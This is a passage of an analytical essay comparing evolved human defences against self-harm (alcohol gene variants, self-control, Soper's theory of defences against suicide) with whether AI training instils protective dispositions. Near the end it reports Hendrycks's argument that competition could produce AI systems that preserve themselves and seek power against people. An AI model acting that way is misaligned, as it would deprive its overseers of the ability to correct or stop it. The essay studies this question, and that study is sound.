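There is good evidence that selection favoured at least the ADH1B variant, which accounts for around 70% of copies of the gene in much of East Asia. Kevin Galinsky and colleagues found in 2016 that selection had apparently favoured the same change independently in Europe, where it is still uncommon. In 2018 Yukinori Okada and colleagues examined the complete genomes of 2,234 living Japanese people and found signs of selection within the last 2,000 to 3,000 years around both the ADH genes and ALDH2.

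It is harder to show that alcohol was the reason the ADH1B variant spread. In a 2010 study of 38 populations in China, Yi Peng and colleagues dated the spread to between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago. The variant was most common where people had grown rice earliest, so Peng's team suggested that it protected early farmers from drinking too much fermented rice. But rice farming also brought crowded villages, stored grain and new infections, and we cannot tell from a map which of these mattered.

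A rough calculation suggests that the harm from drinking was not enough on its own to spread the variant. Suppose the variant rose from 1% to 70% of gene copies in 8,000 years, or 320 generations. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies would have grown 231-fold, which takes an advantage of about 1.7% per generation. Now suppose that 5% of people without the variant became dependent on alcohol, that the variant halved this risk, and that dependent people had 15% fewer children. The advantage would be 2.5% × 15%, or just under 0.4%. To reach 1.7%, about 20% of people would have to become dependent and have about 17% fewer children. That is possible if drunken accidents and fights killed many young farmers, but nobody has counted those deaths.

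Other explanations do not involve drinking. David Goldman and Mary-Anne Enoch suggested in 1990 that these variants might have protected people against parasites, since a change in how the body handles acetaldehyde could make the body less hospitable to them. The enzymes also process substances other than alcohol, including a form of vitamin A. Selection might also have acted on a neighbouring gene and carried the ALDH2 variant along with it.

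Ancient DNA can help to separate the effects of selection and migration, which are particularly hard to tell apart in Japan. The genome of a woman who lived on an island off Hokkaido more than 3,000 years ago suggests that she could tolerate alcohol well. She belonged to the Jomon, hunter-gatherers who lived in Japan before rice farmers arrived from the continent. If the farmers brought the protective variants with them, the variants could have become common in Japan partly because the farmers became numerous there. One genome is not enough to determine how much of the change was due to migration and how much to selection.

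The alcohol gene variants are therefore the best candidate for a human defence that evolved against a particular form of reward tampering, but even here it is unproven that drinking drove the selection. If the parasite explanation is right, the variants' protection against alcoholism is a side effect.

### Does selection favour self-control?

A general capacity for restraint would protect people from many hazards at once, including new ones, and it is heritable. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 31 twin studies, Yayouk Willems and colleagues found a correlation in self-control of 0.58 between identical twins and 0.28 between fraternal twins. Since identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 60%. In *Impulsivity is a heritable trait in rodents*, researchers bred rats according to how often they responded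 too early in a task that required waiting. Impulsive parents had litters with a larger share of impulsive pups.

Twin studies find more inherited variation in self-control than we would expect if selection had strongly favored it for long enough. This complicates the usual explanation that people with more self-control left more descendants. Mutation could maintain some of the variation, or selection may not have consistently favored more self-control.

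Present-day data fit the second possibility. In 2013 Robert Power and colleagues used records of 2.3 million Swedes born between 1950 and 1970 to compare how many children people had. People diagnosed with substance abuse had fewer children than the general population, which fits the usual explanation, but their unaffected brothers and sisters had slightly more. Siblings share many of the same genes and some of the same upbringing, so whatever raises the risk of addiction in a family may also lead the members who don't become addicted to have more children.

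Genetic studies of people without any diagnosis suggest the same. David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui (2022) found that, among about 410,000 British people, those whose genes predicted more education, higher earnings and better health tended to have fewer children. Siliang Song and Jianzhi Zhang (2024), also using British data, linked gene variants associated with risk-taking in men to having more children. Both findings go against the assumption that the genes of cautious, patient people are spreading, though neither is about self-control itself.

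These results can be consistent with addiction being harmful. Suppose 10% of people with an impulsive disposition become addicted and have 20% fewer children than average, while the other 90% have 3% more. Together they have 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.03 = 1.007 times the average number of children, so the disposition spreads slightly despite the harm to those who become addicted.

Contraception makes it risky to apply these findings to the past. Impulsive people today may have more children mainly because they plan fewer pregnancies, which would have mattered much less 10,000 years ago, and reckless parents may once have lost more children to hunger. We do not know whether selection favoured self-control for most of human history. Premise 3 requires that it did, at least where reward is concerned, and no measurement yet supports that.

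### What keeps most people safe

Humans have been safe from direct brain stimulation mostly because they lack access to it. Nobody could do it before the twentieth century, and it still takes a surgeon. When researchers provided access, many rats and some patients behaved as though they had little other protection.

Drugs are different because they are easy to get in many places, yet most people who try them avoid ruin. Protections specific to one substance, such as the alcohol variants, explain some of this. But most Europeans have neither variant, can easily get cheap alcohol and never become dependent on it, so broader protections must also exist. These may include satiety, boredom, attachment to other people, the habit of thinking ahead, and laws and customs that limit how much people drink.

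That broader protection exists but is incomplete, as the figures for heroin show, and selection may have produced it only indirectly. People probably evolved to care about their children because neglected children died, with or without drugs. Caring about children then gives a drinker a reason to stop. If this is right, much of our resistance to reward tampering is a by-product of wanting other things, which is close to what Tomasik proposed. A new mind could have that protection without our ancestry if its designers managed to give it goals about the world and those goals kept controlling its behavior.

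## Suicide and the theory of evolved defences

Caring about other people and about the future may keep most drinkers from ruin, and it may also keep most people alive when they are in despair. C. A. Soper, a psychotherapist and independent researcher, thinks humans needed more than this. In his theory, our ancestors became intelligent enough to see death as an escape from pain. This put them in grave danger, and their descendants evolved defences through natural selection. His theory is the most developed version of premise 3 for a danger that comes from self-understanding. Soper thinks the ability to represent their own death puts people at risk, whereas in the anvil problem AIXI is supposed to be at risk because it lacks that ability.

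### How common suicide is

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Suicide data* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 1.1% of all deaths. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) reports the rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. The true figure may be higher, because only 86 of the 183 countries in the estimates register deaths well enough for WHO to use their records directly, and officials sometimes record suicides as accidents.

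Many more people think about suicide than die by it. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* gives US figures for 2024, when 14.3 million people reported having serious thoughts of suicide, 4.6 million making a plan and 2.2 million making an attempt. In 2023, the latest year with a count of deaths, 49,246 people died by suicide. Roughly 290 people reported serious thoughts of suicide for each death.

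These figures support premise 1, that humans rarely ruin themselves, and also show that the danger is real. Todd Shackelford, an evolutionary psychologist who published Soper's academic book on the theory, recalls in *Foreword* (2021) that Soper began by asking why more people don't kill themselves.

### Pain and brain

Soper (2017), in *Towards solving the evolutionary puzzle of suicide*, begins with pain, which protects animals by being so unpleasant that they act to end it. He thinks emotional pain works the same way. Normally the action that relieves the pain also deals with its cause, as when a lonely person looks for company.

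In Soper's theory, suicide also requires the intelligence to imagine one's own death and recognise that the pain would then stop. He thinks almost everyone acquires this ability, usually in their teens. He considers suicide a harmful side effect of pain and intelligence, two useful adaptations that evolved for other reasons. He compares it to the difficult births caused by babies' large skulls, and to the many years children depend on adults while their brains grow. Selection reduced those problems through complex changes to human bodies and behaviour, and Soper expects it to have done the same for suicide.

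Swanepoel and Soper (2024), in *Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide*, compare people to orangutans, which live with the constant danger of a fatal fall but seldom fall because they are equipped for life in the trees. Soper and Shackelford apply the same reasoning to other species and doubt that any non-human animal can intentionally kill itself, because that ability would probably not have survived selection without matching defences.

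Soper divides the human defences into two lines. *Fenders* operate all the time and keep most people from seriously considering suicide. *Keepers* are emergency measures that stop someone who is considering it from acting. (His thesis called them krols and shiltons.) Each line can work on the pain or on the brain:

| | Acting on pain | Acting on the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Fenders | A resting mood slightly better than neutral; flattering self-deception; enjoyable hobbies; a rosy, often religious, view of the world | Taboos and moral rules that keep the idea of suicide out of reach |
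| Keepers | Emotional numbness, which weakens the urge to escape | Loss of the ability to plan and organise |

Soper inferred what the keepers should be like from what they would have to do. Intense and lasting emotional pain should trigger them. They should not appear before puberty, when there is nothing for them to prevent, and they can be drastic, because almost any disability reduces fitness less than death does. He expects them to work most of the time but not always.

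### Humphrey and the role of culture

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey sees a similar danger but relies more on culture to explain how people survived it. In *The Lure of Death* (2018), he argues that humans, unlike other animals, came to understand that death ends a person's mental presence as well as their bodily one. In a popular version of the argument, *Why Do So Many People Want to Die?*, published in Sapiens, he supposes that this idea arose with language about 100,000 years ago. It would have given people who feared oblivion a new reason to live, but it would also have given people in despair a reason to die.

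Humphrey thinks the first people to conceive of suicide would have had no immunity to the idea, innate or acquired, so suicide could have spread among them like measles. Today religion, law and civic custom help to contain it. He suggests that suicide may have caused the near-collapse of some early human populations, which researchers usually blame on conflict, climate or disease. He accepts that we cannot expect any fossil evidence.

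He does have modern evidence that suicide can spread. The anthropologist Charles MacDonald found that waves of suicide had passed through small villages on the Philippine island of Palawan, where people were generally peaceful and contented. Children there grew up hearing of relatives who had killed themselves and came to see suicide as an option. MacDonald suspected that some disaster early in the twentieth century had started the first wave.

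Rates elsewhere also change too fast for genetic evolution to explain. According to Kurdistan24's *WHO Warns Suicide Remains a Global Crisis*, the age-adjusted worldwide rate fell by 35% between 2000 and 2021, less than one generation. In 2021 it ranged from 4.0 per 100,000 in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region to 11.5 in Africa. Underreporting may explain some of that gap, since families and officials have most reason to hide a suicide where the taboo is strongest or the law forbids it.

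But culture cannot easily explain why the suicide rate is low everywhere. Humphrey mentions places where it is ten times the average elsewhere. Ten times the world rate would be 89 per 100,000 a year, or about 2% of people over the 25 years from age 15 to 40. Even where custom has failed badly, something keeps the other 98% from suicide over those years.

A taboo on suicide is more likely to have arisen because people saw the harm a suicide does than because cultures without such a taboo died out. If so, people learn this protection rather than inherit it.

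Humphrey's account also complicates premise 2, that people manage without a correct theory of themselves. He thinks the danger began when people *correctly* understood that the mind dies with the body. People who believe in an immaterial soul deny this, and their mistake may protect them if they expect their troubles to follow them after death, or endanger them if they expect paradise. Soper lists unrealistically hopeful beliefs among the fenders, so on his account too, people may be safer with such beliefs than with an accurate view of the world.

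### What the theory explains

In *Evolution and suicide* (2024), the psychiatrists Riadh Abed and Paul St John-Smith consider Soper's theory the most persuasive evolutionary account of suicide so far. They credit it with explaining why suicide is unique to humans, exceedingly rare before the age of ten and absent among people with severe intellectual disabilities.

These facts support the claim that suicide requires a certain level of understanding. In *Choosing Death Over Survival*, Chatterjee and Rai (2021) call this level a "cognitive floor", below which a person cannot form the intention. But the facts don't show that people above the floor have evolved defences, because young children's lack of understanding doesn't tell us what stops adults.

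The theory is also meant to explain why doctors are so bad at predicting who will die by suicide. Swanepoel and Soper report that at least 95% of patients rated as high-risk do not take their own lives, and that prediction is little better than chance. On their account, the brain has already detected and acted on any warning sign a doctor could see, so the deaths that still occur are close to random.

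The 95% figure doesn't need an evolutionary explanation. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 patients will die by suicide in the coming year, and that an excellent test flags 80 of those 100 and only 10% of everyone else. It flags 10,070 people, and more than 99% of them don't die by suicide that year. Even an excellent test for a rare event can produce mostly false alarms. If prediction really is little better than chance, that needs explaining, but poor measurement could explain it. The warning signs also can't have lost all their value, because Swanepoel and Soper themselves say that nearly every psychiatric diagnosis carries a raised risk of suicide.

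### Mental disorders as a last line of defence

Swanepoel and Soper's boldest claim is that common mental disorders, including many cases of depression, addiction and psychosis, are keepers. On their view, severe and lasting distress causes both suicidal thoughts and the symptoms of the disorder, and the symptoms usually stop the person from acting on the thoughts. Depression reduces the energy and concentration that a plan requires. Addiction dulls distress, though it brings new dangers. Hallucinations may make self-destructive thoughts easier to resist by making them seem to come from outside. Most people who die by suicide have a diagnosable disorder, but this doesn't show that the disorder caused the death, because a defence against suicide would also be common among people at risk of it.

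They point out that depression is strongly associated with suicidal thoughts but only weakly with acting on them. They add that risk can rise as symptoms begin to ease, which makes sense if the symptoms had been holding the person back. However, one of the two studies they cite for this measured suicides in the first week and month after a stay in a psychiatric hospital, when patients also no longer have staff looking after them.

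Swanepoel and Soper still say that mental illness should be treated and that medication has an important role, and they want doctors to relieve the underlying distress as well.

Abed and St John-Smith accept much of the theory but consider this its least supported part. One of their objections concerns sex differences. About 2.3 men die by suicide for every woman, so they argue that if disorders prevent suicide, women should have more of the most disabling ones. But severe psychotic illness is equally common in both sexes or more common in men. Women do have more mild and moderate depression and more anxiety, but Soper does not count anxiety as a defence because many other species share it.

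Soper could answer that men face a greater danger to begin with. An emergency defence would then activate more often in men and also fail more often, so men would have both more severe illness and more deaths. That would answer the objection, but it would also make the theory compatible with almost any ratio of illness to deaths. To test it, researchers would need a measure of the danger that does not depend on rates of illness or death.

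Abed and St John-Smith next object that, if Swanepoel and Soper's theory is right, people with chronic physical pain should have more suicidal thoughts and more mental illness. Pain patients do have more anxiety and depression. But Abed and St John-Smith know of no reports that these patients have higher rates of severe psychotic illness, and they think the world's many pain clinics would have noticed if they did. This is stronger evidence against the idea that psychosis is a defence than against the idea that depression is one. A lack of reports is also weaker evidence than a study that looked for the effect and did not find it.

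The theory has more trouble explaining mild depression, which removes the cheerful mood that Soper regards as a front-line defence but leaves energy and the ability to plan largely intact. A mildly depressed person has therefore lost a fender without gaining much of a keeper, and it is unclear why selection would have favoured this.

Abed and St John-Smith also raise the possibility that some disorders evolved because visible suffering brings help. The anthropologist Edward Hagen defends a theory of this kind in a reply to criticism from Soper and Shackelford (Hagen, 2023). He argues that depression and suicidal behaviour are signals of need that other people believe because they harm or endanger the person sending them. Most of the deaths would then be unintended. Chatterjee and Rai object that the factors that predict suicide after self-harm differ from those that predict accidental death,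 which suggests that the suicides are not just accidents.

*The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide* (Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich, 2013) reviews an older hypothesis that selection could favour suicide in people who burden their relatives and are unlikely to have children. The hypothesis fits the evidence badly. Many of the people who die are young, and Humphrey thinks most of them would have recovered and gone on to do well. He adds that most were trying to end their own pain, and that their deaths often devastate their families.

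### Would ordinary motives be enough?

A simpler view is that people stay alive because they want things they can have only while alive. Hunger, curiosity, affection and fear of injury are much older than any thought of suicide, and selection favoured them for reasons other than preventing it. Similarly, most parents could walk out on their children, and many have been tired enough to imagine doing so. Few do, and their love for their children can explain this without a special evolved defence against leaving.

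Soper's fenders are hard to distinguish from motives of this kind. A cheerful temperament protects against despair, but it also helps people keep looking for food and friends after a setback, so selection could have favoured it in people who had never thought of suicide. Keepers are more distinctive, because the ordinary-motives view gives no reason to expect despair to trigger a mechanism that makes action harder.

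Swanepoel and Soper propose testing whether suicidal thoughts tend to come early in an illness, as they should if the symptoms are a response to the thoughts. That order alone would not show that the symptoms are a response, since a bereavement might cause both, with the thoughts appearing sooner. Abed and St John-Smith suggest also checking whether the disorder fades once the suicidal thoughts have gone.

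People with severe intellectual disabilities could provide another test. They go through puberty and can suffer great distress, but are not at risk of suicide. If the brain produces depression in response to that risk, they should become depressed less often than other people in equal distress. If they became depressed just as often, Soper could still say that selection had tied the defence to puberty rather than to the risk. It would also be hard to measure distress and depression fairly in people who may not be able to describe them.

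Researchers could also follow patients in treatment from day to day and compare times when they are equally distressed but differ in energy. The theory predicts a higher suicide risk when they have more energy. Confirming this would not show that exhaustion evolved to prevent suicide, because exhaustion makes every plan harder to carry out.

### Inferring a past danger from present safety

Survivorship may distort our view of the past crisis, though it does not distort the present suicide rate. Nobody has observed a human population that could conceive of suicide but lacked defences against it, so Soper and Humphrey have to infer what would have happened to one.

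At least three histories could explain today's low suicide rate. The danger of suicide may have been severe until defences evolved. It may never have been severe, because people already had enough reasons to live. Or it may have been severe for many groups, and we descend from one that happened to avoid it. We can't tell which of these happened from today's low rate alone. Nor has anyone identified people born without the proposed defences, whom researchers could study as doctors study people born unable to feel pain.

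Soper's theory doesn't require a catastrophe. Humphrey's 100,000 years are about 4,000 generations. In that time, a variant that parents always pass on to their children can go from 1% of the population to 99% with an advantage of only 0.23% per generation. If suicide killed even one person in 200 before they had children, a variant that prevented half of those deaths would have had time to spread.

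A defence as harmful as depression would need a larger danger to justify it. Suppose that a keeper disables 20% of people at some point in their lives and that they have 15% fewer children as a result. This reduces the population's reproduction by 3%. If the keeper prevents nine in ten suicides among people who have not yet had children, selection favours it only if more than about 3.3% of people would have died that way without it. That is about three times suicide's current share of deaths at all ages. The figure is not implausible for people with no such defence, but nobody has a way to measure it. Fenders that barely reduce reproduction, such as a slightly brighter mood, would have been worth having against a much smaller risk.

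## Natural selection and AI training compared

The evidence so far comes from people and other animals. Premise 4 of the selection argument is that AI training has no process that leaves machines with protective dispositions. Developers discard a great deal during training, from single actions that score badly to whole models. Whether this could protect machines, as natural selection may have protected people, depends on whether damage to the system ever affects what developers keep.

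### A slow filter around a fast learner

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why learning from final outcomes alone is so slow, using the example of a business owner whose only feedback is whether she goes bankrupt. She makes millions of decisions about staff, premises and prices, and after some years she receives a single bit of information about them. If the business fails, she cannot tell which decision caused the failure. Across enough businesses, good decisions will be more common among the survivors, but many owners will go bankrupt in the process.

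Real companies therefore guide their decisions with quicker measures, such as how many people use a product each day. These can mislead, since a company can gain users and lose money on every one of them. Bankruptcy removes companies that follow a misleading measure for too long.

Gwern sees the same arrangement in animals and in some AI systems. An *outer filter* keeps or discards whole learners based on how they turn out, while *inner learning* takes place within a single agent's life or run. Inner learning is fast because it has plenty of signals, such as pain, but it goes wrong when those signals stop tracking what matters. The outer filter is slow and wasteful, but it depends on the real outcome, so over time it replaces learners whose signals mislead them.

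In these terms, premise 3 is that an outer filter gave people inner signals that keep them safe, and premise 4 is that AI systems have no such filter. But at least one group of AI agents had an outer filter, and it shaped the signals they learned from.

### Thirty agents playing capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play a team game in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams of two competed on a randomly generated map for five minutes, and the team that captured the other side's flag more often won. Each agent took 4,500 actions in a match. Agents that received a reward only for the final result learned nothing.

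The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. In the inner learning, ordinary RL adjusted the agent's network to collect these rewards. The outer filter acted on a population of 30 agents. From time to time the training program compared two agents and, if one was losing too often to the other, replaced the loser with a copy of the winner. Each number in the copied reward table had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. The new agent then had 1,000 games to learn before its rewards could change again.

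The outer filter selected agents only for winning, so an agent that accumulated its own rewards while losing matches risked replacement. Over 450,000 games, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when opponents captured a flag both doubled. As that penalty grew, the agents spent more time defending their base. The finished agents won more often than strong human players, and a team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents.

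The growing penalty resembles pain in that nobody chose its final size, it apparently spread because agents that had it won more matches, and it changed how they behaved. So premise 4 is false if it means that AI training can never include a filter that strengthens a useful aversion. But these agents had no way to ruin themselves. A tagged player reappears at its base, and no action in the game could alter an agent's network or its reward table, so being careful with either gave an agent no selective advantage.

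The agents also inherited more than animals do. A replaced agent received the winner's rewards and everything the winner had learned, whereas a child whose parents learned to stay away from a cliff has to learn this again or hear it from somebody. Natural selection can preserve only what genes can carry, which favours general signals such as pain. The capture-the-flag filter could also preserve one particular trick. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that their outer process was greedy, meaning it favoured whatever was winning at the time. Such a filter could easily remove an agent whose caution loses a few matches every week but prevents a disaster once a year.

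### Who writes the rewards

In most AI training, people decide what to reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that this undermines the usual comparison with evolution. That comparison treats evolution as a search that found the human brain, and training as a search that finds a network. Byrnes prefers to compare evolution to the engineers, the human genome to the code they write, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult human to the trained agent.

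One of Byrnes's reasons is the amount of computation required. An automated search has to run a huge number of candidates, so it suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to handle countless shapes and colours. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer but works by fairly simple principles that people can write down. Byrnes cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the game *StarCraft II*. People wrote all the many components of its learning algorithm, except perhaps for the values of some settings. By this standard the capture-the-flag filter was not much like evolution either, since it adjusted 13 rewards and some settings within a design that people had written.

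Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that, among other things, calculates rewards. He expects developers to build something like the learning part and largely ignore the rest. They would write their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy and obvious, and improve it by trial and error.

But many inherited protections, including pain and the fear of heights, seem to be in the part Byrnes expects developers to ignore. If he is right, an AI system will begin with only the protections its developers thought of, which supports the selection argument. Developers do have one big advantage over natural selection, which is that when a robot breaks its own arm, they can find out why and rewrite the reward without waiting for thousands of robots with slightly different rewards to break theirs. This only works if they notice the damage and are able to try again.

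Byrnes was writing when GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was among the most advanced language models. He conceded that GPT-3 was a kind of learning algorithm and that an automated search had produced it, but he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. Language models have since become far more capable, and they now learn a great deal during a long task. Training shapes how they do this, much as evolution shaped how people learn. His distinction between an algorithm that people write and behaviour that the system learns is therefore less clear than it was.

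### Editing a learner instead of discarding it

Quintin Pope, who with Alex Turner criticised explanations that appeal to selection pressure, has a different objection to the comparison. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, while the methods for controlling them stop working. Pope thinks humans advanced so suddenly because almost everything that animals learned had previously been lost. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, but death erases the results, apart from whatever people have passed on through culture. In the same period natural selection takes one step, by making some genes slightly more common.

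AI developers instead adjust one network repeatedly, and each adjustment builds on the last. Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another, but in the example Pope gives, the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

Natural selection can protect people from cliffs only by favouring genes that make falls hurt or heights frightening. It cannot correct a person's mistaken belief about a cliff, so the person has to learn the rest. Training can correct a model's response directly. If a model deletes files it needs during a practice task and gets a low score, the next adjustment makes that action less likely. Pope expects such changes to carry over to similar actions in similar circumstances. Training can therefore instil some kinds of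 caution much faster than natural selection could, and without destroying any learners.

Training can also remove caution as fast as it instills it. Someone who gets away with a thousand reckless shortcuts still has working pain nerves, but a network that earns high scores for them may lose whatever caution it had, because training changes the same connections that produced the caution. Learned caution may also not carry over to circumstances that differ too much from those in training. A burn hurts whatever caused it, but a model that has learned not to delete its files may still corrupt its own memory.

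Pope says that if the mechanisms behind human evolution do not operate in AI development, we should not use evolution to forecast AI at all. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute about Hutter's argument. Hutter could not cite human safety as a reason for confidence, as the selection argument also concludes. But supporters of the selection argument could not treat a machine's lack of ancestors as a reason for alarm either. They would have to examine how developers trained the machine.

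### Evolving a network before it learns

The arrangement that Pope attributes to evolution is rare in AI, but researchers built a small version of it in 2026. They evolved the starting connections of a population of networks, let each network learn for a while, and then scored its performance. The next generation inherited the best networks' starting connections, with small random changes, but nothing those networks had learned. This is closer to natural selection than the capture-the-flag experiment was.

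One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks lasted about five steps, no better than untrained ones, while networks trained in the ordinary way lasted all 1,000. But given the same random situations, the evolved networks pushed the cart in the same direction as the trained ones more often than chance would explain. In another task, networks had to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. After 4,000 generations of evolution, a network needed 148 rounds of training to reach the target, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved.

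Selection can therefore produce a readiness to learn that hardly shows in behaviour before any learning takes place, like the capacity for pain in the terriers raised in isolation. If a machine had a protective disposition of this kind, a test that gave it no chance to learn might miss it. The experiment is only a demonstration, though, since the networks were small enough to train on a laptop and neither task gave them a way to harm themselves.

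### Did evolution succeed?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that the human case is encouraging. People who worry about AI often point out that natural selection favoured reproduction yet produced humans, who use contraception. Cannell replies that the result matters more than the motives. He estimates that humans, measured by the number of copies of their genes, are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. He attributes this to many layers of protection. Each layer fails in some people, but the species carries on. If too many layers began to fail, the genes of people who consciously want descendants would become more common.

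Pain, the alcohol variants and people's reasons for staying alive fit this description, since none of them protects everyone. If Cannell is right, a filter without foresight can build adequate protection out of unreliable parts. But natural selection could do this only because people fail separately. One person's fatal mistake leaves almost everyone else alive and slightly changes which genes are common. A million copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so a situation that ruins one copy could ruin every copy that encounters it.

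Commenters on Cannell's essay objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives, not large populations. One commenter imagined a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than others, although each copy slightly reduces the offspring of every member of the species. The gene would spread to everyone, even if the species died out as a result. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and between species, which works against such genes. The commenter replied that selection within a population is far stronger. Our large numbers may therefore be a fortunate side effect of selection between genes.

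Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually led to ruin, we might have found traces of earlier civilisations, perhaps built by dinosaurs or elephants, that had died out. He recognises that survivorship makes our own case weak evidence. The lack of such traces is weak evidence too, because as far as anyone knows, no other animals on Earth ever built a technological civilisation that could have failed.

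### What each trial can teach

The protection a filter can build depends partly on how much information it gets from each trial. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived an upper limit for natural selection. They measure information by how far selection makes the outcome of evolution differ from what would have happened without it. If selection determines which of the four DNA letters appears at each of n places, it has added 2n bits. The most it can add in one generation is:

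ΔD ≤ kNC

Here ΔD is the information gained, N is the population size, and k is the number of parents that selection acts on for each offspring, normally two in humans. C measures how much fitness varies. When differences in fitness are small, C is the variance of relative fitness divided by about 1.39.

In the earlier example, half the population is reckless and leaves 1% fewer offspring than the careful half. The variance of relative fitness is then 0.000025, so C is about 0.000018. If the population has 10,000 members, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.000018, or 0.36 bits about recklessness per generation. Selection can act on other traits at the same time. If all causes together gave relative fitness a variance of 0.1, the limit would be roughly 1,400 bits per generation for the whole genome.

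The real gain can be much lower, because selection must also keep removing new harmful mutations. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 with 1,000 variable places in its DNA maintained only 88 bits under weak selection, less than a tenth of a bit per place. Some earlier calculations limited natural selection to a fraction of a bit per generation, which Hledík and colleagues attribute to ignoring chance. When they included chance, weak selection was far more efficient than strong selection, much of which only makes a variant spread faster than it needs to.

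In pass-or-fail RL, each attempt provides at most one bit of information, and Gwern suspects it usually provides less. It provides a full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely. If one attempt in 1,000 ends in ruin, each attempt provides about 0.011 bits on average, which is still about 300 times as much as one life provides to natural selection in the example of the reckless and the careful. A million attempts would also include about 1,000 failures to learn from.

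The learner must then work out which of its actions mattered. Gwern quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on a program that learned to play the video game *Pong*. Suppose it plays 100 games, makes 200 decisions in each, and wins 12. The program then makes all 2,400 decisions from the games it won more likely, and all 17,600 from the games it lost less likely, including the good ones. The mistakes average out over many games, and after about 200,000 games the program was slightly better than the built-in opponent. This approach is crude, but methods of this type needed between a third and a tenth as much experience as an evolutionary method that compared whole networks without tracing their decisions.

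| | Natural selection | Capture-the-flag agents | Pass-or-fail RL on one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | Rewards, settings and learned networks | The actions the network tries |
| What counts towards the score | Surviving offspring | Matches won | Whether the attempt passes |
| What counts as failure | Leaving few or no descendants | Losing too often to another agent | Failing the attempt |
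| What the next trial inherits | Genes, and some learning through culture | The winner's network, rewards and settings | The adjusted network |
| Number of trials | About 4,000 generations in 100,000 years, each with thousands of lives | 450,000 games | About 200,000 games for the *Pong* program |
| Most information per trial | 0.00004 bits per life, for a 1% disadvantage shared by half the population | About one bit per game | One bit, or 0.011 bits if one attempt in 1,000 fails |

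Whether natural selection or AI training prevents self-harm depends more on what counts as failure than on how much information each provides. Anyone who dies in childhood leaves no descendants, whether or not anybody foresaw the danger. An AI system that damages itself gets a lower score only if the task makes the damage possible and the test detects it. Suppose a coding agent writes a working program but corrupts its own notes. If the test checks only the program, the agent passes, and a million more attempts won't teach it to look after its notes.

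Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Training can produce protective dispositions, but it favours them only where damage lowers the score. Natural selection similarly offers little protection against harms that strike after people have finished having children.

### Caution copied from human text

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. If natural selection and hard experience have made people careful, their writing should reflect this, from safety manuals to memoirs of addiction. A model could then learn to be careful from that writing without passing through any filter itself. Pope thinks models get their values and goals much more from their training data than from the design of their networks.

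He also compares human culture to training data that each generation leaves for the next. He estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. A language model has access to much of that record from the start, so training might also leave it with protective dispositions without requiring it to fail at anything.

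But text contains only part of what protects people. Warnings did little to protect Brand's patients, who could not feel pain. Similarly, a model might give excellent advice about backing up files and still overwrite the only copy of its own notes mid-task because that is the quickest way to finish.

Writers also pass on their mistakes. Gwern argues that people handed down traditional medicine for centuries even though hardly any of it works, apart from simple treatments such as setting broken bones. Human writing is full of recklessness, and a model that predicts text well must be able to imitate both careful and reckless people. Its later training will heavily influence which of them it resembles when it acts.

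Some dangers a model could face hardly appear in human experience, such as editing its own memory or shutting down the computer it runs on. People have warned one another about cliffs for thousands of years, but no writer has had to make these decisions, so a model would have to extend human caution to them by analogy.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Pope considers this riskier than changing a network's design because repeated rounds could lead a model away from human values, though he expects the risk to be manageable. In terms of the Price equation, the danger is imperfect copying. If each round preserved 95% of the previous round's caution and developers didn't select for caution along the way, only 36% of the original caution would remain after 20 rounds.

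### Developers and customers as breeders

Developers do not release every model they train, and customers abandon products that work badly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this competition amounts to natural selection. AI systems differ, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features of the successful ones, so the three conditions for natural selection hold. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, Hendrycks expects competition to produce AI systems that preserve themselves and seek power. If he is right, AI systems will acquire dispositions to protect themselves, including from people.

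Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced many meek and obedient dogs. People often killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept such dogs from breeding, so aggressive dogs were less likely to leave descendants. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw.

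AI development also differs from ordinary natural selection in how new versions arise. Engineers can predict some effects of a change, so they can make large changes at once, while evolution mostly proceeds in small steps. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so successful features spread from one line of descent to another. Boudry and Friederich think these differences would remain if AI systems did the engineering, because those systems could also plan ahead.

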